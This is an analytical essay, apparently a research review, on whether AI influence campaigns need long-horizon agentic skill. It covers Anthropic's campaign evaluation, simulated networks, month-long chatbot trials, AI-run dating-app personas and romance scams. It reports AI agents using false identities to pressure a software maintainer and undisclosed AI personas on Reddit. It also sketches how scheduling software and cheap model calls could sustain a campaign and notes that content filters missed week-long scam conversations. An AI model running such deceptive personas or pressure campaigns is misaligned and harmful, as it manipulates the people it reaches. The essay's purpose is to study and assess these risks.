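Saturation means the model can do nearly everything the simulation requires, but not how much more it could do, so it isn't reassuring by itself. The argument that the result is inconclusive depends on the simulation being easier than a real campaign. That is plausible, since Anthropic had to make the test harder only one model generation earlier, but a saturated test can't show how much easier it is.

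Anthropic's assessment also changed rather abruptly as scores rose. Its summary of the agentic safety tests described Opus 5 as "well below" the capability needed to run an autonomous operation, yet Opus 5 scored 26.0 on polarisation, only 2.5 points less than Mythos 5.1. The gap on voter suppression was larger, at six points, and Anthropic may have based its overall judgment mainly on that. Even so, only a small difference in score seems to separate a model that is clearly incapable from one that may be over the threshold.

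The other reason is that, in the test, Claude played the users the campaign was trying to influence. Part of Anthropic's threshold concerns effects that only occur in people, such as coming to trust the model during an interaction or still holding a changed belief afterwards. Anthropic is developing a more realistic evaluation and for now treats the model's effectiveness against real people as not established.

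### What the scores leave out

Anthropic accurately calls the result a campaign execution score. It measures something close to agentic capability as applied to campaigns (*a* in the first section's notation), not what the campaign achieves (*C*). An agent could probably earn many of the points by opening accounts properly, posting at sensible hours, replacing banned personas and revising its slogans every week, even if real readers would have ignored everything it posted.

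This limits what we can learn from Opus 4.8. If a test awards points for recovering from suspensions, models that recover will score higher, but their campaigns won't necessarily change more minds. Recovery still matters, because a campaign that loses all its accounts can't change any.

A median score can also hide failed runs. If an agent's eight runs scored 5, 8, 29, 29, 30, 30, 30 and 30, the median would be 29.5, the same as Mythos 5.1's score for voter suppression, even though two campaigns had collapsed. Nothing in the published results suggests that Mythos 5.1 failed in this way. But if a covert operator gets only one attempt, and one mistake may expose the whole network, the operator would care more about the worst runs than about the median.

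The test also compares whole models, so a difference in total score between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 could come from planning, memory, coordination of personas or the quality of the posts. Anthropic varied friction in the earlier version and scale in the later one, but didn't vary planning, memory or coordination separately in either. Scores at the lower difficulty levels would help a little. If a model did well with a few personas over a short time but badly with many personas over a longer one, and its individual posts stayed equally good, scale would be the likely cause of the drop.

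A more direct test would keep the model fixed and remove one ability at a time:

- Memory. The agent loses its notes between simulated weeks in half of the runs.
- Planning. Half of the runs use a fixed schedule written at the start, and in the rest the agent can revise it.
- Coordination. In half of the runs, each persona acts without knowing what the others are doing.

To test whether the thresholds are coupled, an experiment would also have to vary persuasive skill, for example by having different models write the posts. The table shows a made-up result, in points of average attitude change across the audience.

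| | Ordinary writer | Very persuasive writer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Strong planner | 0.8 | 1.2 |

In this example, the persuasive writer adds 0.1 points to a badly planned campaign and 0.4 to a well planned one. If an effect of 1 point counted as dangerous, only the good planner and the persuasive writer together would reach it. This would be good evidence for coupled thresholds. If the persuasive writer had instead produced 1.2 points with either planner, a threshold for persuasion alone would have been enough.

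### A simulated network with simpler attackers

*Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to measure how a campaign affects its audience. The simulated network had 1,000 accounts, each with an invented age, occupation, personality and interests, and the accounts followed one another in realistic patterns. Programmed probabilities determined when an account would read, post, reply, share or like. Google's Gemini wrote the posts and replies.

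The researchers varied the attackers' share of the accounts across seven levels, from 0 to 45 per cent, and ran each configuration five times. They tested three strategies. In "narrative release", the attackers spread a prepared message through ordinary posts and replies. In "narrative support", they watched the discussion, identified the dominant view and amplified it. In "counter-narrative reaction", they also identified the dominant view, but posted an opposing message in reply to posts that expressed it.

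The researchers measured reach as the share of ordinary accounts that read at least one of the attackers' messages. To measure belief before the campaign and at four points during it, they asked a language model to answer questions about the campaign's message as each account would.

| Strategy and topic | Reach | Agreement with the message without attackers | Agreement with attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
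| Release (immigration) | Low and variable with few attackers, over 80% when they held 30% of accounts | Fell over time | Fell more slowly with few attackers, rose with many |
| Support (China, Europe and the United States) | Typically over 80% at every level | Rose | Rose slightly more |
| Counter-narrative (the war in Ukraine) | Over 90% in four of five runs when attackers held 4% of accounts | Rose | Fell at every level, and substantially with many attackers |

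For the counter-narrative strategy, the message in the table is the one that the attackers opposed, so falling agreement is a success for them.

These attackers needed almost no long-horizon agentic capability. Fixed rules determined their actions, and people chose the topic, audience and strategy. The language model performed short tasks, such as writing a reply, identifying the dominant view in a sample of posts or judging whether a post expressed it. Buitrago López and colleagues describe the operations as AI-enabled or hybrid rather than fully autonomous. Yet the attackers reached nearly everyone in some runs and reversed a trend in opinion.

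A little software and many short model calls were enough to change opinion in the simulation. If the simulated audience behaves like a real one, this is some evidence against the claim that sustained campaigns need long-horizon agentic capability. The Bangladeshi video pipeline was similarly simple but did not adapt to its audience, whereas the attackers in the counter-narrative runs responded to their audience, using only one step for each response.

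The simulation also left out the conditions in which agentic capability would be most useful. It had no moderation, so the attackers did not have to replace suspended accounts or hide their links to one another, and it had no recommendation system that could bury their posts. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 got most of its advantage from handling obstacles like these. The two sets of results are compatible if agentic capability matters more when a platform has defenses. Without moderators, attackers following a few simple rules might do nearly as well as those with an excellent planner.

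The attackers also had a larger share of accounts than a real operator would probably control across a whole platform. Four per cent of this network is 40 accounts, but four per cent of a platform with 10 million users would be 400,000. A real operator might need that share only within one community, such as the members of a local politics group. The researchers used shares of 30 and 45 per cent to test extreme conditions.

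Comparing the release and counter-narrative strategies does not isolate the effect of adaptation. Only the counter-narrative attackers respond to what others post, but the two strategies also had different topics and aims. People, or models playing them, may be easier to persuade about the war in Ukraine than about immigration. The researchers acknowledge this and warn against treating the results as a general ranking of the strategies. They gave every account both short-term and long-term memory without varying either, and they suggest studying adaptive strategies in later work.

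### How belief change was calculated

The way Buitrago López and colleagues summarise belief change has a possible weakness. For each account, the model answers five questions about whether a statement is true, and its answers become five numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers normalise the numbers and compare the sets from before and after with a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q*, with average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, it is

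JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *Pᵢ* log(*Pᵢ*/*Mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *Qᵢ* log(*Qᵢ*/*Mᵢ*).

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It doesn't show the direction of the change.

The measure normally requires each set of numbers to add up to one. If the researchers scaled the answers to meet this requirement, the measure can miss a large change of mind. Suppose an account's five answers are all 0.2 before the campaign and all 0.8 afterwards. The account has gone from doubting the statement to believing it, but after scaling, both sets become (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and the divergence is zero. The measure would detect only changes in the size of the five answers relative to one another.

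The paper's graphs of average belief over time don't have this problem, since they show the level of agreement directly. The table's findings about opinion come from those graphs, so they would still hold if the divergence scores were misleading.

### Do simulated people respond like real ones?

In this network, a language model predicts how beliefs change. At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model an account's persona and all the posts the account had read, then asked for the account's answers. Posts from the start of the campaign are still in the prompt at the end, so the procedure doesn't simulate forgetting. Real people do forget, as the follow-ups to the single-conversation experiments showed. The simulation could therefore make repeated exposure look more effective than it is.

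The simulated accounts' opinions also shifted in runs without attackers. Agreement fell in the immigration discussion and rose in the other two. Opinions in real debates can drift too, but this drift could reflect how the model tends to respond to a long list of posts on a subject. Comparing each campaign with the runs without attackers helps correct for this drift, but it can't correct for a model that is too easily swayed by the attackers' posts in particular.

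Another likely source of error is how easily the simulated accounts get attention. Very few people accepted Chen and colleagues' offer of a paid chat, and the Internet Research Agency's Twitter posts went mostly to a small minority of users. A simulation in which 40 accounts reach more than nine-tenths of the network may have made getting attention, the hardest part of a campaign, too easy.

Another problem with Anthropic's test is that Claude both runs the campaign and plays its targets. The campaign's messages and the simulated users' responses might therefore reflect the same assumptions about what people find convincing. Using several developers' models to play the targets would reduce this problem, though those models could still all share the same mistaken ideas about people. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, raises a similar concern about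 Anthropic's separate assessment of whether the model behaves as intended. Many of the evaluators in that assessment came from the same model family, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions.

Some of the errors could understate the danger. A simulated user might spot machine-written text more reliably than a busy person, or stay polite and unmoved where a lonely person would form an attachment. Without comparing simulated users with real people, we can't tell whether the simulation overstates or understates the danger overall.

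Researchers could make part of that comparison with existing data. For example, the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues recorded people's opinions before and after conversations with many different models. A team could give simulated participants the same starting opinions and conversations, then check how closely their opinion changes match the real ones. The simulation might rank the models correctly but get the size of their effects wrong. If three models move people by 4, 8 and 12 points and the simulation predicts 8, 16 and 24, the ranking is correct but every effect is doubled. That simulation would be accurate enough to show that one model is more persuasive than another, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

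Buitrago López and colleagues say future work should calibrate their simulated operations more closely against traces of real ones and measure outcomes over longer periods. The second may be harder, because a simulation that matched people's responses to nine-minute chats could still be wrong about eight weeks of contact. Trust, boredom and suspicion have little time to develop in nine minutes.

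## What happens when AI systems work on real people for days or weeks?

Researchers have rarely studied how real people respond to the same AI over several weeks. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that few studies even ask participants for their opinions again some weeks later. But a few trials have now had people talk with the same AI for a week or a month, and investigators have documented scams that depend on long relationships.

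Repeated conversations could influence a person more than a single conversation because they add up to more contact. If so, a chatbot that kept no memory from one day to the next would do almost as well as one that did, and long-horizon agentic capability would add little. The gain might instead depend on memory, such as recalling what someone said earlier in the week, or on planning, such as waiting several days before asking for a favour. A trial has to vary contact, memory and planning separately to tell these explanations apart.

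### A week of text messages

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which scammers befriend or court someone by text for weeks or months and then talk them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one part of the study, volunteers agreed to text two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They thought the study was about how people form relationships online. One stranger was a person from the first author's university with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent with an invented identity. Both followed a seven-day plan for building a platonic friendship, which the researchers based on scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

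Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner, especially emotionally, and 46 per cent installed the AI's app, compared with 18 per cent who installed the human's. A difference in overall trust this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 1,000.

The result for the apps is less secure because only 22 people finished the study. About ten of them installed the AI's app and about four installed the human's. Each participant dealt with both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people complied with only one. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, six people complied only with the AI and nobody only with the human, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 3 per cent of the time. If no one installed both apps, the split was ten to four, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 18 per cent of the time. The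 AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some people may just have preferred the productivity app.

Nobody in the study was asked to install the app after a single conversation. Some participants might have agreed after 20 minutes of friendly chat, in which case the other six days added nothing. Participants also typically sent the AI 70 to 80 per cent of their messages, so it had more contact with them than its rival did. It may have won more trust because it talked more, because it was a better listener, or because its attentiveness led people to talk to it more.

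The agent needed some memory but hardly any planning. Each morning, software gave the model its persona's backstory, the day's agenda, a summary of every earlier day and the last 20 messages. Another component controlled whether the agent sent a friendly message after a long silence. The researchers had already planned what the agent should do on day three to make the request on day seven more likely to succeed. The main model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only had to conduct the day's conversations and stay in character.

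The agent sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, but people accepted excuses such as being forgetful that day. Such excuses may therefore repair many of the mistakes treated as fatal in the earlier eight-week calculation. But the participants had reason to be forgiving, because they believed the researchers had introduced them to two real people, and they had promised to keep texting, unlike someone who gets a message from an unknown number.

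Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to lack of time or interest, not distress. For an influence campaign, though, losing nearly a third of its contacts in a week would matter as much as how far those who stayed trusted it.

### Four months on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the accounts' comments after Reddit let the forum's moderators release them.

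The experiment lasted four months but involved very little repeated contact. The archive contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so the AI commented only once in nearly every thread. For some comments, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Models then wrote 16 possible replies, other models judged them in a tournament, and the software posted the winner after a random delay. This process resembles the reply-selection method that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025, and it doesn't require remembering earlier threads or planning later ones.

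Users of r/ChangeMyView award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Publicly reported totals range from 6 to 12 deltas per account, and the 33 accounts in the archive posted an average of about 46 comments each. The AI evidently changed some people's minds, at least by their own report. Judging how persuasive it was requires knowing how often human comments in the same threads earned deltas, and whether the accounts with published totals were typical. People who post their views on the forum have asked to hear the other side, so they are unusually willing to listen. A delta also doesn't show whether the person still held the new view a month later.

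The accounts did have to maintain a deception beyond any one thread. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 per cent of the comments claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnic group or having survived trauma. That is about 20 claims per account, all visible to anyone who looked through its history. Even so, the accounts ran until the experiment ended, and the researchers themselves contacted the moderators in March 2025. A persona can apparently last for months on a busy forum if nobody has much reason to check it.

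Moderators and users objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, invented identities to win their trust, and profiled them from their posts. At least some of the agents had instructions to disregard ethical considerations. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the study's principal investigator received a formal warning.

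These objections also limit what researchers can learn about sustained influence. The most realistic test would be a covert campaign that returned to the same people for weeks, but it would raise the same objections more strongly. Gressel and colleagues could use deception because an ethics board had approved it, participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers explained everything to them at the end. Other researchers have mostly studied people who know they are talking to an AI.

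### A month with a chatbot

The largest of these trials comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for friendship and others cold and formal. They randomly assigned each person a version, with or without memory of earlier conversations, and a subject (personal matters or UK policy). A separate group of 1,506 people had just one session.

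The warm versions lost some of their appeal with repetition. In the first session, participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations was about 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose during the month for everyone. When the study ended, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of participants who had a single session, which implies that roughly 28 per cent of the single-session group did so.

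The main result closest to a persuasion effect was a difference in beliefs about AI. After a month, people who had talked to the warm versions scored about 5 points higher on belief that AI systems are really conscious than people who had talked to the cold ones. In the single-session group, the difference was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Kirk and colleagues conclude that this change in belief requires repeated interaction.

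However, the month-long group answered at the end of its final week, while the single-session group answered about five weeks after its only conversation, so part of the gap could be forgetting. If 80 per cent of an effect survives each week, as in the earlier illustration, an initial effect of 2.7 points would shrink to 0.9 in five weeks, and the difference in timing would explain almost half of the gap. The goodbye task avoids this problem because both groups did it straight after talking to the model. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one session or a month, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

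The researchers did assign memory randomly, and it made surprisingly little difference. Participants noticed it. When asked whether the model seemed to remember their earlier conversations, those whose model had memory gave an average rating of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the model. It made them see the model as slightly more of a friend and less of a tool, by 3 points (95 per cent interval 0.5 to 5.5). With an interval that wide, the trial could easily have missed effects of a point or two, though probably not large ones.

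In this trial, contact seems to have mattered more than memory. That is evidence against the idea that sustained influence needs much agentic capability, but it applies best to chatbots that people know are chatbots. People are unlikely to be suspicious when a known chatbot forgets their job, but the same lapse can expose a covert persona. Memory may therefore be more useful to a covert campaign for avoiding discovery than for winning affection. The model in the trial also had no goal to reach by the end of the month, and memory is more useful to an agent that has one.

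OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, by text or with one of two kinds of voice. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one.

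Neither trial was designed to measure persuasion over the month, although Kirk and colleagues' trial came close. In its policy conversations, the model argued in favour of a policy, and participants rated their support before and after. Since half of these participants used a model with memory, the ratings might show whether memory makes a model more persuasive. They would be less useful for judging the effect of repeated arguments for the same position, because participants chose from 25 topics and could move on to a new one.

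*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults. Each participant discussed one topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants reported how much the conversation had changed their opinion, so researchers can compare how persuasive the first and fourth conversations felt. But there was no control group that discussed a neutral topic, and people can misjudge how much their opinions have changed. An apparent gain over four weeks could also come from news coverage, or from participants learning what answer the researchers seemed to expect.

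| Study | Length and people analysed | What differed between groups | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | 7 days, 22 people | AI or human partner | Trust, installing an app |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, 1,996 people | Warmth, subject and memory | Attachment, wellbeing, beliefs about AI |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks, 981 people | Text or voice, type of conversation | Loneliness, dependence |
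| Carrillo and colleagues | 4 weekly sessions, 770 people | Model and topic | Self-reported opinion change |

None of these studies compared an AI that could revise its plan between sessions with one that couldn't, so they provide almost no evidence about planning. They provide some evidence about repeated contact and a little about memory.

A week may be a sensible minimum length for future studies. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form. If so, single-conversation experiments end before any influence that depends on a relationship could appear.

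### Who keeps talking?

The month-long trials largely did not test whether an AI system can keep people's attention. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, and 91 per cent of the people who began the conversations were still taking part at the end. If people left at a steady rate, the study lost less than 1 per cent of them between one session and the next. In the Italian study, only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, which is equivalent to losing about a quarter at each session. Some of those who left may never have started, but the difference shows how much retention can vary even among people who sign up for research.

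Payment also affects how long people talk. Fang and colleagues asked participants to talk for at least five minutes a day, and they averaged 5.3. A few talked for much longer, up to almost 28 minutes a day, but most seem to have done the task and stopped. A campaign that relied on conversation would probably have most of its contact with a small group of enthusiasts. That could be enough for a fraud, where one victim may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it would be less effective for changing the result of a referendum.

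### Scams that depend on long relationships

Some users of fake dating apps paid to continue talking to AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September threat report that also covered the nine influence operations, describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles that users saw. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Users had a limited number of messages and could buy more.

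Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or up to 94 for each user. If a person needed 30 seconds to read and answer each message, the same work would take nearly 20,000 hours, which is two weeks of full-time work for about 250 people. This is the strongest real-world evidence in the report that AI can handle a very large number of personal conversations at once.

The system still relied heavily on people and ordinary software. The studio recruited gig workers to handle live video calls and follow users back on social media, which made the other profiles look more credible. When a worker sent messages, another AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The operators' instructions moved each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages. Separate software generated fake likes and visitors and recorded which users had begun to suspect a bot. The apps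 also brought in people who wanted to meet someone, so the personas never had to find an audience.

The studio's aim was also easier than persuasion because the studio earned money as long as people kept chatting, whether or not they changed their minds. Anthropic does not report how long typical relationships lasted or how much users spent, so we can't judge from the number of conversations how much influence the personas had.

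Romance-baiting has a harder goal, because the victim has to hand over their savings. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to send the messages. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff followed scripts to find victims and build their trust. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money.

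All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 on said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish their writing or draft replies from the chat history. But none described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end, or even one in which it did all the trust-building. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since forced labour was still cheaper than model access. They also considered the final stage too important to delegate to AI, because one mistake could waste weeks of work.

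Gressel and colleagues expect AI to take over most of the early work but think people will probably keep control of the last step. This would be a sustained operation with little AI autonomy. A script would set the long-term strategy, a model would conduct the daily conversations, and an experienced criminal would make the few decisions that require improvisation. Better long-horizon agents could replace the criminal too, but most of the human labour would already have been automated by then.

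Long relationships can also make misuse harder to detect. The researchers generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three commercial content filters. The filters correctly identified none of them, and every message they flagged was harmless. One of these filters caught 98 per cent of a set of tax scams, which contain obvious threats. A friendly question about someone's day contains nothing for a filter to detect, even if it is part of a long fraud. Anthropic found the same problem with the dating apps, where no single exchange showed that the operator was deceiving people for money.

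### Recruits and gatekeepers

A campaign can also focus on a few people who have access to something valuable. The recruitment attempt in Syria, which Anthropic links to an operator aligned with the Chinese government, targeted people who might have access to ethnic Uyghur units in the newly formed Syrian army. The operator offered them money for reports on those units.

Claude did much of the work that would normally need an Arabic speaker and an analyst. It sorted messages the operator had collected from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, profiled people by weaknesses such as money trouble or separation from their families, and helped plan a recruitment effort lasting several days. During the conversations, it translated replies and played an expert who checked whether the operator's messages sounded convincing.

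The operator still chose whom to approach, conducted the conversations and prepared the results for people higher up, probably including a case officer. Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic does not say whether anyone accepted the offer. The case shows that someone without the right language or training can use a model to keep up a delicate conversation for days, but not that the model could have run the recruitment alone or that the messages worked.

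In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident that involved less human direction. During a test, AI agents used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a shared program. The maintainer refused. The agents had turned to social influence as a means to an end, which is the possibility that most concerns people who worry about AI systems acting for themselves.

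We can infer little from one refusal about how often such attempts would succeed, especially with someone busier or less careful. But it does show a weakness of targeting a gatekeeper, because agents that need one particular person's approval can't succeed if that person keeps refusing, whereas the dating apps could lose thousands of users and still make money from the rest.

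## Can large-scale influence do without long-horizon agents?

The scams and dating apps in the previous section kept large numbers of relationships going, although their models mostly handled one message or one day at a time. Scripts, databases and experienced criminals handled the long-horizon work. Cases like these seem to contradict the necessity claim, which holds that influence stays below a dangerous level until an AI system has enough long-horizon agentic capability. How much they count against it depends on whether that work was still necessary. If it wasn't, no operator needs a capable agent, but if a person, program or distribution channel did it instead, an operator who has none of these still needs a capable agent.

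### People plan and the model writes

Planning takes far fewer hours than the work it directs. In the earlier illustration, keeping in touch with 1,000 people for eight weeks took 4,000 hours, while the manager who revised the strategy worked 128. A model could handle the 24,000 contacts for about $1,200. If the manager earns $50 an hour, planning adds $6,400. Automating the manager would save most of the remaining $7,600, but a campaign at that price is already cheap. One plan can also serve a much larger audience: with a million targets, the contacts would cost $1.2 million, while the planning might still cost $6,400.

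In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) expects that every side in an election will soon have these tools, so the difference will lie in how each side uses them. He also thinks persona design matters more than the choice of model. These are judgements rather than measurements, but if he is right, the quality of a campaign will still depend on human decisions.

In this case people do the long-horizon work, and they become a bottleneck only when a campaign needs many plans. A separate strategy for each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies, at 128 hours each, would take 28,416 hours. Finishing in eight weeks would require about 89 full-time planners. A government could hire that many, but a small firm would probably settle for one national plan and lose any advantage from local ones. The necessity claim therefore fails for an operator with competent staff, unless a campaign becomes dangerous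 only when it has hundreds of separate plans.

### Software keeps the schedule and the records

Olejnik imagines a local candidate whose system chats with voters about housing. Within a few messages, the model infers that a voter cares more about schools than transport and adjusts its argument accordingly. He thinks the whole operation could run on one laptop. The operator could run an open model privately, because commercial providers may detect or disrupt their customers' activity.

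Ordinary code could keep an influence campaign going for two months. A scheduler picks the next voter, and a database supplies the earlier messages and any notes, such as one about schools. The model writes one reply, the program saves a summary, and the session ends. Code can also adapt the campaign a little, for example by moving a tenth of the posts each night from the theme that drew the fewest replies to the one that drew the most. The campaign might look very different after six weeks, even though each step used at most one day's figures.

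But the program can choose only among the themes it has been given. It can't add a new one when a scandal makes housing irrelevant, or detect that half the replies come from journalists investigating the accounts. If there is a 2 per cent chance each day of an event the program can't handle, the chance of getting through eight weeks without one is 0.98⁵⁶, or about 32 per cent. If a person checks the system every morning, the campaign loses about a day to each such event. Software can therefore do most of a planner's work, but someone still has to be available to step in.

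Here the long-horizon work goes into the program, mostly before launch. An AI system could do much of it, as Claude did for the Malaysian election platform. Agents have their longest measured time horizons in software, so a model that would manage a campaign badly week by week might still write a program that manages it tolerably. The operation would then need agentic capability for a few days of programming and later repairs, rather than for two months of campaign decisions.

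### An assistant with a billion users

An influential assistant might not need a campaign. OpenAI announced on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If 1 per cent of them asked about an election in a given week, they would have 12 million conversations about it. Chen and colleagues paid $2.64 for each chat when they recruited people through Meta's platforms with a $1 reward. At that price, an outsider would spend about $32 million for the same number of conversations.

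The company that owned such an assistant, or a government that controlled the company, could slant its answers slightly. This would require no personas, posting schedule or record of who had heard what. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots, argues that small nudges, such as a selective choice of facts, can add up to significant influence.

Several experiments have tested assistants that slant their help without openly trying to persuade. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and its slant showed up in their posts and in their answers to a later survey.

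Two later experiments by an overlapping team appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some saw suggestions in favour of the tests as they typed and could accept them with the tab key. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote without help. That is about 12 points on a 100-point scale. The effect is at least as large as the average effect of an openly persuasive chat in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, though the topics and scales differ too much for a close comparison. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

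Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a separate study of how people write with AI, offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw.

Chatbots that answer questions can have a similar effect. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, secretly conservative or neutral. In one task, participants divided a city's money among four services, asked the model for feedback and then revised their budgets. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6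 points and gave education 5.0 more. In the other task, on obscure policies, four-fifths of participants began by asking what the policy was. Because people came to the model for information, it didn't have to start an argument or hold their attention.

However, the liberal model did not increase support for policies that liberals usually favour any more than the neutral model, which also moved people in that direction. An assistant can evidently influence opinion even when nobody has deliberately given it a slant.

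In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured choices by randomly marking a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored and letting 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a real book to keep. The last column gives the share of books participants named as promoted that really were promoted, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
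|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Secrecy cut the chatbot's advantage over the search engine by about half, but the chatbot still nearly doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Most people probably care less about which novel they get than about whom they vote for, so a similar political slant might have much less effect.

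None of these experiments continued the slant for weeks, but a rough calculation shows what that might add. If a slanted answer moves a user by 1 point, the user asks about the subject once a month, and 40 per cent of any effect remains a month later, the effect would level off at 1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.7 points just after a conversation and 0.7 points just before the next. If half of a country's adults used the assistant this way, average opinion would shift by between 0.3 and 0.8 points for as long as the slant lasted. Mor Naaman, a researcher on the writing experiments, told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election.

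The influence could also spread to people who don't use the assistant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a social network in which 60 per cent of people communicate with the help of a slanted AI. Average opinion on abortion always moved towards the AI's side. It moved most when the two sides were almost equal and the AI favoured the smaller one.

### What a slant can't do

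A slanted assistant could become much less persuasive if users discovered its slant. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 60 British policy issues where they had been especially persuasive in an earlier experiment. When participants saw a notice of the chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions, it became less persuasive on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a general warning helps.

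Warnings had much less effect in the writing and shopping experiments. In the second writing experiment, with 1,097 people, telling participants about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference to how far their opinions shifted. The labels on sponsored books had no clear effect either. Perhaps people can discount an argument once they know its purpose, but find it harder to discount an idea they have already worked into their own essay. The owner of a secretly slanted assistant wouldn't issue a warning anyway, so a journalist, a rival or an auditor would have to find the slant first.

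The audience is split among several assistants. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, puts Google's Gemini app at a billion users a month and Meta AI at more than a billion. Someone who uses two assistants may notice when their answers disagree. But *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* notes that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average, and comparing assistants won't correct a slant they share.

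A fixed slant also can't respond to events. An instruction to play down the cost of a pension reform stops helping the reform's sponsors once the debate shifts to who will run the scheme. A fixed slant can't bring 5,000 people to the same square on the same afternoon either. Both kinds of influence require someone to keep changing the instructions.

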